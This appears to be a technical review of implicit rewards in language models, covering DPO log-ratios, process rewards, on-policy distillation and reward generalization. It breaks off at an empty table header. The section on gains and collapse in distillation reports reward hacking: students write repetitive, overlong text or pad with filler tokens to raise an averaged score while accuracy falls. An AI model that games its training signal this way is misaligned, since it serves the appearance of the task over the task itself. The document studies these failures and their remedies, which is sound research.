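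Using an exact advantage as a reward does not harm the final policy. The best action in every state has an advantage of zero, so an agent can take the highest-scoring action at each step, whatever the discount factor. In experiments, agents also learned faster with the advantage than with the true reward.

Errors in the learned advantage cause problems. If the compared pieces have equal length, adding a constant to every step doesn't change the predicted preferences, so the best action might score 0.1 instead of 0. An agent that can walk in a circle would then do so forever, collecting 0.1 points per step and never finishing its task. If the best action scored −0.1, the agent would finish as soon as possible, even in a task where it should keep going.

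Knox and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds with simulated preferences. In 75 of 1,080 runs, an agent that used the learned advantage as a reward performed differently from one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. In 73 of those 75, the total learned advantage of the best loop correctly predicted which agent did better. The researchers could reduce the error by adding zero-reward steps to the training data after the end of the task.

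Text has no loops, but a constant error per token still adds up over a long answer. An extra 0.01 points per token adds 3 points to a 300-token answer. DPO's scores have no such arbitrary constant because the model's probabilities sum to 1. If developers use these scores as the reward for training a new model with the same β and reference model, the optimum is the DPO model itself.

Without a KL penalty, the same scores favor long answers. Wherever the end-of-text token has a negative score, some other token has a positive one, and every later state has a token that scores at least zero. An agent that maximizes the sum of the scores would therefore always do better to keep writing there.

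Knox and colleagues show that the two theories of preferences make identical predictions when both pieces of behavior start in the same state and finish the task, and the transitions are deterministic. Complete responses to one prompt meet these conditions, so it makes no difference which theory is right for them. In a long conversation, however, someone who compares two replies may think about where each would lead. The score would then be an advantage defined over turns of the conversation, and the best reply would score zero whether the conversation was going well or badly.

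### When training falls short of the optimum

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls the remaining ambiguity "unproblematic" for comparing policies if the model is exactly optimal and the environment stays the same. But Skalse and Abate consider exact optimality unrealistic, and their paper on sensitivity proves that even tiny departures from it can matter. Two policies can be arbitrarily similar while the rewards behind them rank policies in nearly opposite orders.

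This happens when the reward has little influence on behavior. Suppose the reference model gives two responses equal probability, β is 0.1, and the first response earns 0.001 points more. The optimal model writes the first response 50.25% of the time, so an error of half a percentage point would reverse the inferred ranking. The theorem describes the worst case, and an error of this size would not reverse the ranking if the difference in reward were large. However, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) finds that none of the standard models of behavior is robust to a wrong discount factor or to wrong transitions.

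Stopping early is one of several ways developers' training methods depart from the optimum. Suppose the reference model gives a bad answer 50% of the time, a decent one 49% and an excellent one 1%, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. At the optimum, the excellent answer has the highest log-ratio score. But a basic reinforcement learning update changes each answer's logit in proportion to its probability times its reward minus the average reward, which is 0.51 here. After one step of size 1, the logits have changed by −0.255, +0.240 and +0.015. The decent answer scores well above the excellent one because the model rarely produces the excellent one. In a real network, an update also affects similar answers, so the numbers would differ, but early scores would still depend on how often the model produced each answer.

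DPO has a related problem when a dataset contains only one judgment about a pair. A reward gap of 3 points makes the recorded choice 95% likely and a gap of 5 makes it 99.3% likely, so the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, and no finite gap minimizes it for that pair alone. The gap's final size depends partly on the learning rate and the length of training, not only on how much better people thought the preferred response was.

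Some algorithms also limit how far each update can go. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, stops encouraging a token once its probability has risen by a set fraction, commonly 20%, since the last batch of samples. If a token with an advantage of 1 and another with an advantage of 10 both reach this limit, each log-ratio rises by log 1.2, or about 0.18, and the scores no longer reflect the tenfold difference in advantage.

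When developers train without a KL penalty, there is no β to convert log-ratios into rewards. In the two-token example, the exact optimum would always write AA, so you couldn't tell from its probabilities that BA is worth more than AB. Skalse and Abate prove that, outside the very simplest environments, a strictly optimal policy generally doesn't determine how its reward ranks other policies. A real run stops before every alternative reaches zero probability, so its log-ratios are finite, but they depend on the course of training as well as the reward.

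Finally, training covers only a small fraction of possible contexts. Skalse and colleagues show that behavior puts no constraint on rewards in situations the agent never reaches. A softmax policy gives every text some probability, so in theory it would eventually reach all of them, but a finite training run leaves out nearly all long texts. The network still produces logits for those texts, and the formula still converts them into rewards, but these rewards depend on how the network generalizes from the contexts it was trained on. The theorems don't determine how large the resulting errors are in an actual language model.

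### Which uses survive?

The table assumes a model close to its optimum, a known reference model, and responses without tool calls or replies from users.

| Use of the recovered reward | Do the probabilities suffice? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking responses to one prompt | Yes | Nothing |
| Measuring the gap between two responses to one prompt | Up to scale | β |
| Comparing the average reward of two models on the same prompts | Up to scale | β for the size of the difference |
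| Comparing responses to different prompts | No | β, and human comparisons across prompts or the true reward of one response to each prompt |
| Locating the reward in a particular token | No | Knowledge of when the designers paid the reward |
| Predicting a retrained model's behavior when some tokens are banned | Yes | The same β and reference model in retraining |
| Predicting a retrained model's behavior under a different discount factor | No | β and the split of the reward among tokens |
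| Predicting behavior with new tools or users | No | How the reward depends on outcomes, and how likely each outcome is |

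## Do per-token scores show which tokens helped, and can models be trained on them?

In standard RLHF, the whole reward comes at the end of a response, so an optimal model's log-ratio score for each token is the change in soft value caused by that token. Developers would like to train on these per-token scores because a single reward for a 5,000-token solution doesn't show which line was wrong. The scores of real models may not match these changes in value, but this can be tested fairly directly.

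### Checking the scores against sampled continuations

These changes add up, so the scores of the first *K* tokens total the change in soft value since the prompt. Each soft value is a kind of average over the ways in which the reference model might finish the response:

$$\beta \sum_{t=0}^{K-1} \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = V^*(s_K) - V^*(s_0), \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\big]$$

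In the two-token example, when the first token is A, the reference model is equally likely to produce AA, which has a reward of 2, or AB, which has a reward of 0. The formula gives log((*e*² + 1)/2) = 1.434, the same value as the soft Bellman equation.

One can check a trained model by cutting a response at some point, having the reference model finish it many times, and scoring the results with the original reward to estimate the value at the cut. Doing the same from the prompt gives the value at the start. The value at the cut minus the value at the start should equal the sum of the trained model's per-token scores up to the cut.

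Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. If the reference model succeeds with probability *p* from some point, the soft value there is β log(1 − *p* + *p e*^(1/β)). With β = 0.1, the token scores in a first step that raises *p* from 20% to 60% should add up to 0.110. If the step lowers *p* from 20% to 1%, they should add up to −0.299. With β this small, the total depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two probabilities, so going from 1% to 2% adds nearly as much as going from 40% to 80%. The total approaches the plain change in the chance of success only when β is large.

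The check is practical for whole steps but requires many more samples for single tokens. A hundred continuations from each point would be enough to detect a step that triples the chance of success, but detecting a token that raises that chance from 60% to 61% would take about 20,000 from each.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on their own reward model in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*. They cut solutions to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, at random points and tried each of the five most likely next tokens at each cut. A small model then finished the solution once from each of the 2,500 resulting texts. The summed score had some predictive power, as it was higher for the successful continuation in 64% of comparisons between one that succeeded and one that failed. Part of this may come from differences between easy and hard problems. The score of the newly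 added token alone had a correlation of only 0.02 with success.

The second figure is weak evidence either way. If single tokens typically change the chance of success by about 2 percentage points, even a perfect score would correlate at only about 0.04 with one random outcome, and the sampling error with 2,500 continuations is about 0.02. The test also used simple success or failure instead of the exponential average in the formula, so it doesn't show whether the equation holds for a model trained with DPO.

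### Process rewards without step labels

A process reward model scores the intermediate steps of a solution. Training one used to require a label for every step, made by people or by sampling. Math-Shepherd, an influential automatic method, labels a step by finishing the solution several times from that point and checking the answers. With ten steps and eight continuations per step, this takes 80 extra solutions for each problem.

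Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, proposed skipping the step labels. They train a model only on whether complete solutions are correct, with the summed log-ratio as the reward for a solution, and then read off the log-ratio of each step. They justify this with a version of the equation above in which *r* is the model's own summed score:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid y_{\le t})}\big[e^{r_\pi(y)/\beta}\big], \qquad r_\pi(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

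This holds for any model, trained or not, because probabilities sum to 1. It is informative only if the model's summed score agrees with actual correctness on the continuations the reference model might write, not just on the solutions in the training set.

Yuan and colleagues also show that the prefix score lies between the average and the maximum of *r* over the possible continuations, approaching the average for large β and the maximum for small β. They argue that this could make it more accurate than sampled labels, which tend to err toward one end or the other. But lying between two poor estimates doesn't necessarily make the score accurate, and their β of 0.05 puts it close to the maximum. If the reference model writes a continuation 1% of the time, the score is at least that continuation's reward minus 0.23. A high score after a step therefore means that a good solution is still within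 reach, but the step itself may be wrong.

They trained reward models on 33,000 math problems with eight solutions each, starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. To test them, three language models of varying strength (one of them the same Llama model) wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions to each test problem, and the reward model picked the solution whose weakest step scored highest. Averaged over all settings, a version trained with DPO picked a correct solution 50.4% of the time. A version trained with cross-entropy, which treats the summed score as a prediction of correctness, reached 48.4%. Their reimplementation of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8% and required 38.8 times as much computation as the cross-entropy version. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels did not improve the DPO version.

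These results showed that the method took little compute and was competitive in 2024. They are weaker evidence that it assigns credit correctly to individual steps, because the test only required choosing among finished solutions. Choosing at random would have given 39.1%. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's own log-probabilities, without any of this training, gave 45.8%, and that 6.7-point gain is more than half of the total improvement over random choice.

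These models were also far from the theoretical optimum. The DPO version's accuracy when solving MATH-500 problems itself fell from 45.2% to 25.8%. If the log-ratios had equaled a reward for correctness, the trained model would have been the best policy for that reward and should have solved more problems than the model it started from. The only version whose accuracy improved, to 46.6%, was the worst at choosing solutions. A model can evidently rank the reference model's solutions well while moving much of its own probability to bad ones.

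In reinforcement learning, a fixed reward model becomes outdated as the policy starts to write different solutions. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Ganqu Cui and colleagues, 2025) introduced PRIME, which addresses this by continuing to train the implicit reward model on the current policy's solutions. The training labels come from a program that checks the final answers, because labeling every step would make frequent updates too expensive.

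### Do the totals determine the scores inside a response?

Gao and colleagues object that this kind of training constrains only the total score of a response. Many ways of dividing the total among the tokens fit the same label, so the individual scores may reflect formatting or other features that happen to accompany success.

This is consistent with the equation that Yuan and colleagues prove, because the equation uses the totals of all possible continuations to determine the score of every prefix, while the training data may contain only some of them. In the two-token example, the correct scores for AA are +0.194 and +0.566. A model with scores of +0.5 and +0.26 has the same total, but it must then give AB a probability of 29% instead of the correct 7%. Training can correct this error if the data include AB, but if they include only AA, both models fit the data perfectly.

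Real data resemble the second case. Gao and colleagues trained on one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. Once the two solutions diverge, each later prefix has only one known outcome, and the division of credit depends on what the network has learned from other problems. A reward's designers can also redistribute it without changing its total, but that is a separate issue that would remain even with unlimited data.

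Their remedy is to train on every prefix. For a solution with *t* tokens so far, they compute the average score per token,

$$\bar v_t = \frac{\beta}{t} \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \frac{\pi(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

and train the model to make it high for all prefixes of correct solutions and low for all prefixes of incorrect ones. A good first step in a failed solution gets the wrong label this way, but if many solutions share similar beginnings, the errors should average out and leave an estimate of how often such a beginning leads to success.

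They tested this on ProcessBench, a benchmark for locating errors in written solutions to math problems. The table gives F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines performance on solutions with errors and solutions without them.

| Source of the step scores | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 27.8 | 42.4 | 27.5 | 31.9 |
| Correctness of whole solutions (Yuan and colleagues' method) | 25.4 | 42.2 | 27.9 | 30.0 |
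| Endogenous reward | 30.6 | 30.8 | 30.2 | 28.8 |
| Q-RM (explicit) | 38.2 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 37.7 |
| Prefix-value training | 39.1 | 45.6 | 34.0 | 38.3 |

Prefix-value training had the highest average for all four models, but its lead over DPO shrank from 11.3 points on the smallest Qwen model to 3.2 on the largest. Undetermined credit may therefore matter less for larger models, which can learn more from other problems. The endogenous reward stayed near 30 at every model size.

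The format of the solutions may explain part of the difference. The training solutions had labels for steps such as assessing and verifying, but those in ProcessBench didn't. A reward model that relied on the labels would do badly on the benchmark even if it assigned credit sensibly in familiar solutions.

The new method also has a mismatch, because training acts on the average score per token while the signal for a single token is still its ordinary log-ratio. Adding a token with score *s* changes the average by (*s* − $\bar v_{t-1}$)/*t*, where $\bar v_{t-1}$ is the average before that token. If that average is 0.4 and the next token scores +0.1, the token receives a positive reward even though it lowers the model's prediction of success. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the token signal is neither a difference in probability nor an unbiased estimate of future reward, and treat it as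 a local aid to training.

### What the scores add to reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues then used the different scores in reinforcement learning, along with a reward for correct final answers. They also introduced DistRL, which updates both the token that the policy wrote and other likely tokens at the same position. This is possible because a log-ratio reward model scores the whole vocabulary at once. The table shows average accuracy in percent over five sets of math problems.

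| Reward | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 14.5 | 33.5 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| With DPO scores | 14.0 | 34.3 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| PRIME | 15.2 | 34.4 | 3.9 | 9.2 |
| With prefix-value scores | 16.3 | 36.3 | 4.7 | 9.9 |
| With prefix-value scores and DistRL | 16.7 | 37.7 | 4.8 | 10.3 |

Scores from DPO and PRIME helped some models and hurt others. Prefix-value scores helped all four models, though the gains on the Llama models are too small to mean much. DistRL added between 0.1 and 1.4 points. Since every row used the same final-answer check, the quality of the token scores seems to have mattered more than simply having them.

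On the smallest Llama model, simple updates to the reward model during training drove its accuracy toward chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model. The cause was an imbalance between correct and incorrect solutions, since easy problems produce almost only correct ones and hard problems almost only incorrect ones. Giving more weight to the rarer outcome and measuring each solution against the policy's success rate on that problem prevented the collapse.

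### How token scores change during preference training

DPO gives every token's score the same weight in the total. Jiang (2025), in *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models*, describes a variant, DPO-BMC, that tries to credit specific tokens. Another language model edits the undesired parts of the rejected response, using the preferred response as a guide. The edited version replaces the preferred response in training, so the two responses in a pair share most of their text. Training then gives extra weight to the tokens that differ, by an amount that depends on the model's confidence in them. The edited pairs reveal more than ordinary comparisons about which tokens affect quality, because a difference in quality between two nearly identical responses must come from the few tokens that changed.

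In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) measured how ordinary DPO token scores change as a model trains. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 comparisons and recorded its token scores on 200 fixed examples at 15 points during training. Of the tokens whose scores were in the top fifth by absolute value early in training, only 56% were still in the top fifth late in training. Chance alone would give 20%, so the early scores partly predicted the later ones.

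The scores fluctuated most where the reference model was uncertain about the next token. Across positions, the reference model's entropy had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the variance of the score over the second half of training. A large score can therefore mean that the token mattered to the preference, or only that many words would have fit and small changes to the network shifted their probabilities. Earlier work had found large scores on punctuation and line breaks. The altered job-offer summary, where DPO scores picked out the incorrect details, didn't show how often large scores fall on tokens that don't matter to the preference.

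Scores also have a ceiling, because they measure improvement over what the reference model would have written. If the reference model already gives a token a probability of 99%, training can raise its log-probability by at most 0.01, so the token can't get a high score however important it is.

Zhao, Wang and Wu propose turning the scores into weights. A small network takes the size of each token's score and the reference model's entropy, and outputs a weight for that token in the DPO loss. The weights keep changing during training. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6% with this method. When the weights were frozen early in training, the win rate was only 41.2%, which suggests that the early scores were a poor guide. But the average rating on MT-Bench, another test of chat models, fell from 8.2 to 6.9. For a second version of the model,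 low ratings in reasoning, coding and math brought down the average.

Weighting the tokens also breaks the link between log-ratios and rewards. The method amounts to using a different β at each position, and Zhao, Wang and Wu note that the normalizing terms then no longer cancel between the two responses. Reading rewards from such a model with a single β would give rewards of the wrong size.

### Training on a teacher's log-ratios

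On-policy distillation uses per-token scores on a much larger scale. A student model writes a response, and a teacher model computes how probable it finds each token the student wrote. The training signal for a token is

$$\log \pi_T(a \mid s) - \log \pi_S(a \mid s)$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi_S$ the student. Training makes a token more likely when this number is positive and less likely when it is negative. The teacher never has to write anything, and the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. Developers use the method to pass abilities from large models to small ones, and to merge specialist models into one. According to Shao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation*, Kimi K3 uses this log-ratio as its reward, with a limit on its size for stability.

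On average, the signal is minus the KL divergence from student to teacher. For any reference model, adding and subtracting its log-probability gives

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_S}\left[\log \frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_S \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The right-hand side is the KL-regularized reinforcement learning objective with β = 1 and the teacher's log-ratio score as the reward. Distillation is therefore equivalent to reinforcement learning on the teacher's implicit reward. The equation holds for any reference model, and the choice does not affect training. Like other identities of this kind, this one is not evidence that the teacher pursues a reward.

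The reference model starts to matter when developers multiply the reward by a weight λ. For a single choice of token, the best student is then

$$\pi(a \mid s) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_T(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

At λ = 1 this is the teacher. Above 1, the student moves further from the reference model than the teacher did, in the same direction. If there are two possible tokens and the teacher's training raised one from 20% to 50%, λ = 2 raises it to 80%. If the teacher was optimal for some reward, λ = 2 has the same effect as halving β. This would produce a better student only if the teacher's log-ratios are accurate enough to extrapolate.

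Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination*, cite earlier work in which such students outperformed their teachers, but found the opposite in their own experiments. They made each of four teachers by training the student's starting model with reinforcement learning, and used that starting model as the reference. With λ = 1.25, the student did worse than its teacher in all four cases. In three it also did worse than before training, though in one of these the difference was negligible. The largest drop was for Qwen3-4B, from 62.8% to 48.8% on competition math.

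Li, Chen and colleagues tested several weights on one student-teacher pair. Accuracy fell from 52.9% at λ = 1 to 49.9% at 1.25 and 46.2% at 2, while responses grew longer and broke the required format more often. They attribute these problems to noise. Training estimates the reward from the one token the student sampled, and the variance from the extra reward grows with (λ − 1)². This noise remains even when the student is close to the teacher. Their alternative extrapolates the networks' internal activations, which avoids sampling noise, and students trained this way matched or slightly exceeded their teachers. The failure at λ above 1 may therefore come more from how developers estimate the log-ratio than from the direction it gives.

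### Gains, collapse and stalled training

Studies from July to October 2026 found that ordinary distillation, with λ = 1, can work very well or fail badly. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with a teacher produced by reinforcement learning from the same starting model. The student's accuracy on AIME competition problems rose from 20.9% to 37.1%, close to the teacher's 39.3%.

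Training had mostly made the student more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. The gains shrank when both versions had many attempts at each problem. After extra sampling and a manual review, the researchers found no problem that only the trained student could solve. The comparison somewhat favored the original model, which got up to 1,024 attempts on the disputed problems, compared with 256 for the trained one. Still, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* that an untrained student nearly caught up with trained ones when each had many attempts.

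With a Qwen3-4B teacher and a Qwen3-1.7B-Base student, however, accuracy rose from 0.2% to only 5.4%, 99.4% of the student's responses hit the length limit, and 38% contained severe repetition. The teacher's own responses hit the limit only 2.1% of the time and showed no severe repetition. But when Cui, Yan and colleagues ranked the student's original responses by the teacher's average signal, the highest-ranked tenth contained the most overlong and repetitive responses, and almost none were correct. This is likely because each repetition makes the next one easier to predict, so the teacher gives the repeated tokens high probabilities once the pattern has begun.

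Cui, Yan and colleagues call this reward hacking. The identity above helps explain the failure. A student that copied the teacher exactly would reach a divergence of zero, the lowest possible, so the repetitive student could not have done better on the stated objective. But its updates used only the immediate signal for each token, which doesn't account for the bad text that the token leads to. A token's score under the teacher shows whether the teacher would have written it at that point, which is informative only if the teacher handles the preceding text well.

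Training only on responses that stayed under the length limit raised average accuracy on four sets of competition problems from 10.2% to 13.2%, although only about a tenth of the samples then contributed. Accuracy reached 16.4% when the student had already had supervised training, partly because that student was better to begin with.

Wang, Wang and colleagues found another weakness, caused by averaging the signal over a response's tokens. Suppose an incorrect solution has 200 tokens with a total signal of −20, or −0.1 per token. If the student adds 800 filler tokens with signals near zero, the average improves to about −0.02. Stopping after a conventional opening can also give a good average, because the student avoids the difficult part. The researchers observed both behaviors, with the average signal rising while accuracy fell. Limiting or compressing extreme token signals prevented both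 behaviors.

They also compared four teachers for the same student. The most capable one, a 4-billion-parameter model with additional reinforcement learning, produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. To explain this, they compared each teacher's average signal on the student's correct and incorrect responses. The most capable teacher's signal was lower on correct responses throughout training. For the teacher that produced the best student, it was lower on correct responses at first and higher later. This test doesn't show which tokens helped, but it takes little compute and shows whether the scores favor correct responses at all.

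In experiments by Shao and colleagues, the 10% of tokens with the largest gap between teacher and student accounted for 74.6% of the summed size of the updates. The size of an update also depends on how surprising the token was for the student, so the largest updates show where the student is changing most, but not necessarily where it went wrong. When Shao and colleagues gave surprising tokens even more weight, several math scores improved, but both AIME 2025 scores fell for the larger of the two students.

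Training can also stall. In *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared seven pairs of models over 200 updates. The divergence fell by an average of 96.2% when the teacher was the student after further reinforcement learning, but by only 25.1% when the teacher was a larger model. With larger teachers, the student closed between 13% and 48% of the accuracy gap, and the learning signal (measured as the squared size of the gradient divided by twice the remaining divergence) dropped about tenfold while more than 60% of the divergence remained. Supervised training on the teacher's responses first didn't help in the two cases they tried, so this seems to be a different problem from the repetitive collapse. They prove that training succeeds if the teacher is close enough to the student, but they haven't established why the gradients weaken when it isn't.

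The type of teacher therefore matters when reading rewards from a finished model. A student that has almost matched its teacher has nearly the same log-ratios, so its implicit reward is close to the teacher's. If training stalled with most of the divergence remaining, the student's log-ratios can differ substantially from the teacher's, and a low score may only mean that the student never learned to produce that token.

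## How well do implicit rewards judge unfamiliar responses?

People use log-ratio scores as rewards in reinforcement learning, and they also score their own responses to find out what a model's training rewarded. Both uses involve text that wasn't in the training data, so the scores are useful only if they generalize. Researchers usually test this by counting how often the better of two new responses gets the higher score, and comparing the result with that of an explicit reward model.

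### Two rewards from one network

Developers can train both kinds of reward from the same language model, on the same comparisons, with the same Bradley–Terry loss, but the final calculation differs. At each token, the network produces a list of numbers, called a hidden representation, that encodes the text so far. An explicit reward model multiplies the hidden representation at the end of the response by one learned vector to get a score. An implicit reward uses the hidden representation before each token to calculate that token's probability, then adds up the log-ratios.

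An explicit reward model's score depends on an encoding of the finished response, while the implicit score depends on how much training changed the probability of its tokens. Two sentences with the same meaning tend to have similar hidden representations, but they may share few tokens, and making one more probable doesn't necessarily do the same for the other.

If the training reward depends only on meaning, at an exact optimum every wording of an answer has the same summed log-ratio, which is the answer's reward minus the value of the prompt. Differences between wordings would then come from training that falls short of the optimum.

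### Early evidence of a gap

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared the two rewards using three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. They trained each model on one of three datasets: Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH-RLHF), conversations from the Chatbot Arena website, or UltraFeedback, a large set of comparisons labeled by GPT-4. They tested it on new pairs from the same dataset and from five others.

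When tested on the dataset used for training, the two rewards were about equally accurate, with the explicit one ahead in 52% of runs. On other datasets, the explicit reward was ahead in more than 90% of runs. Across all the tests with unfamiliar data, the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 points at worst. This could happen even when the implicit reward did better on familiar data. After training on Chatbot Arena, Mistral-7B's implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit one on new Arena pairs (81.1% to 78.8%) but less accurate on other datasets (62.6% to 64.6%). In some cases the implicit reward did better on unfamiliar data. For example, with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on Arena, it was about a point more accurate on two of the five other datasets.

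A difference of a few points in accuracy had a larger effect on further training. Lin and colleagues had the Gemma model write eight responses to each new prompt, used either the explicit or the implicit reward to pick the best and worst, and trained the model on those pairs with DPO. After two rounds, the model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward, but only to 11.1% with the implicit one.

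### Is judging hard because writing is hard?

One proposed explanation is that a model used as an implicit reward must learn both to write correct answers and to recognize them, whereas an explicit reward model only has to recognize them. The implicit reward gives a correct answer a high score by making that answer more probable, which seems to require learning to write it. In many tasks, writing a correct answer is much harder than checking one.

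*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) proves that this argument fails. The score depends on how much an answer's probability has changed from the reference model, so a correct answer can outscore an incorrect one and still be very improbable. Suppose we multiply the reference probability of every correct answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$ and rescale so that the probabilities sum to 1. Every correct answer then scores exactly δ higher than every incorrect one. If δ and β are both 0.1, the factor is about 2.7. A model that solved a problem once in a billion attempts would then solve it fewer than three times in a billion, yet it would rank every correct solution above every incorrect one.

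The proof shows only that such a model exists, so the researchers also ran an experiment to test whether training finds one. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists believe that finding one is hard in general. The researchers trained Pythia-1B on pairs of routes in which only one route was valid. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward. When prompted to produce routes, the implicit model found no valid ones, even for networks in its training data.

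Yuan and colleagues' DPO model showed a milder form of the same split, becoming better at choosing math solutions but worse at writing them. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of writing may still help explain why DPO sometimes produces worse text than reinforcement learning does. But it doesn't explain why implicit rewards rank responses less accurately.

### How training on one wording affects another

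Their own explanation starts from a single training update. In an explicit reward model, the update raises the score of a new response if its hidden representation is more like the preferred response's than the rejected one's. The exact words affect the score only through that representation. In an implicit reward, the update makes the preferred response's tokens more probable. Since probabilities sum to 1, this takes probability from other tokens that would have fitted in the same places, including synonyms.

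To make this precise, Razin and colleagues hold the hidden representations fixed, so that training changes only the layer that converts them into logits. The preferred response's effect on a new response is then a sum over pairs of tokens, one from each. Each pair contributes the similarity of the hidden representations before the two tokens, multiplied by

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[\bar a = a] - \pi(\bar a \mid s) - \pi(a \mid \bar s) + \sum_v \pi(v \mid s)\,\pi(v \mid \bar s)$$

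Here *a* is a token in the preferred response and *s* is the text before it, while $\bar a$ is a token in the new response and $\bar s$ is the text before that. The first term is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. The rejected response contributes a similar sum with a minus sign.

ρ is positive for identical tokens but can be negative for different ones, most likely when each token would have been a probable choice in the other's place. A paraphrase of the preferred response can therefore lose reward because it has a similar meaning but different wording.

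For example, suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" 40% of the time, "Sure" 30%, "No" 20% and "Nope" 10%, and we train it to prefer "Yes" to "No". For "Sure", ρ is −0.4 with respect to "Yes" and −0.2 with respect to "No", for a net change of −0.2 in units of the update's size. "Nope" also changes by −0.2, while "Yes" gains 0.8 and "No" loses 1.2. Further updates on this pair would also change "Sure" and "Nope" by equal amounts. But if agreement earned 1 point and disagreement 0, the optimal model would score "Sure" the same as "Yes" and one point above "Nope".

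Razin and colleagues prove that when responses are one token long and the hidden representations are fixed, the implicit reward's accuracy on pairs of tokens that never appeared in training stays at 50%, however long training lasts. An explicit reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the direction that separates preferred from rejected responses in training also separates the new ones. Im and Li earlier proved that implicit rewards can generalize to new prompts when the possible responses stay the same, so the difficulty here comes from new wording in the responses.

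### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Real training also changes the hidden representations and uses responses longer than one token, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction under these conditions on four small models. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which were always preferred, and four that disagreed. The explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases of them, the explicit reward was still 100% accurate, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time.

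An accuracy of 2% is much worse than guessing, so the implicit reward had learned to rank paraphrased agreement below paraphrased disagreement, rather than simply failing to transfer. This is an extreme test, though, because the training data repeated the same eight responses for every prompt.

For a more realistic comparison, the researchers trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback. GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. The tests on new subjects used RewardMATH, a math dataset, and the math and code comparisons from *RewardBench* (2024), a standard collection for testing reward models. They also trained models on RewardMATH and tested them on *RewardBench*'s math comparisons, treating this as a change in wording. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

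| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Math and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Math | New pairs from the same dataset | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Math | Math comparisons from another dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Math | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The math results support the theory most clearly. On another set of math problems, the implicit reward's accuracy fell from near-perfect to chance, while the explicit reward's did not fall at all. The chat results are less clear. Paraphrasing and translation lowered the explicit reward's accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit reward's by only 4.4, so the implicit reward was behind mainly because it started lower. Razin and colleagues attribute its lower starting point to the same sensitivity to wording, since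 new pairs from a familiar dataset also express similar content in new words. This is plausible, but the chat experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

The implicit reward was also almost 10 points better when models trained on chat judged math and code. The theory predicts that the explicit reward has no particular advantage there, but it doesn't explain why it did worse, and the researchers don't offer an explanation either.

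The gap remained when explicit models were trained on the hidden representations of every token in the response, and when implicit rewards were trained without a reference model, which rules out two other explanations. A generative verifier behaved like an explicit reward model. Like an implicit reward, it uses a token probability as its score, but it takes the response as input and uses the probability of "Yes". The weakness therefore seems to come from using the probabilities of the response's own tokens as the score.

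### Which reward does better on other benchmarks?

Other comparisons of the two rewards have given mixed results. Each row below compares models of the same size and family, again by percentage accuracy on pairs of responses.

| Test | Model | Preference data | Explicit | Implicit | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
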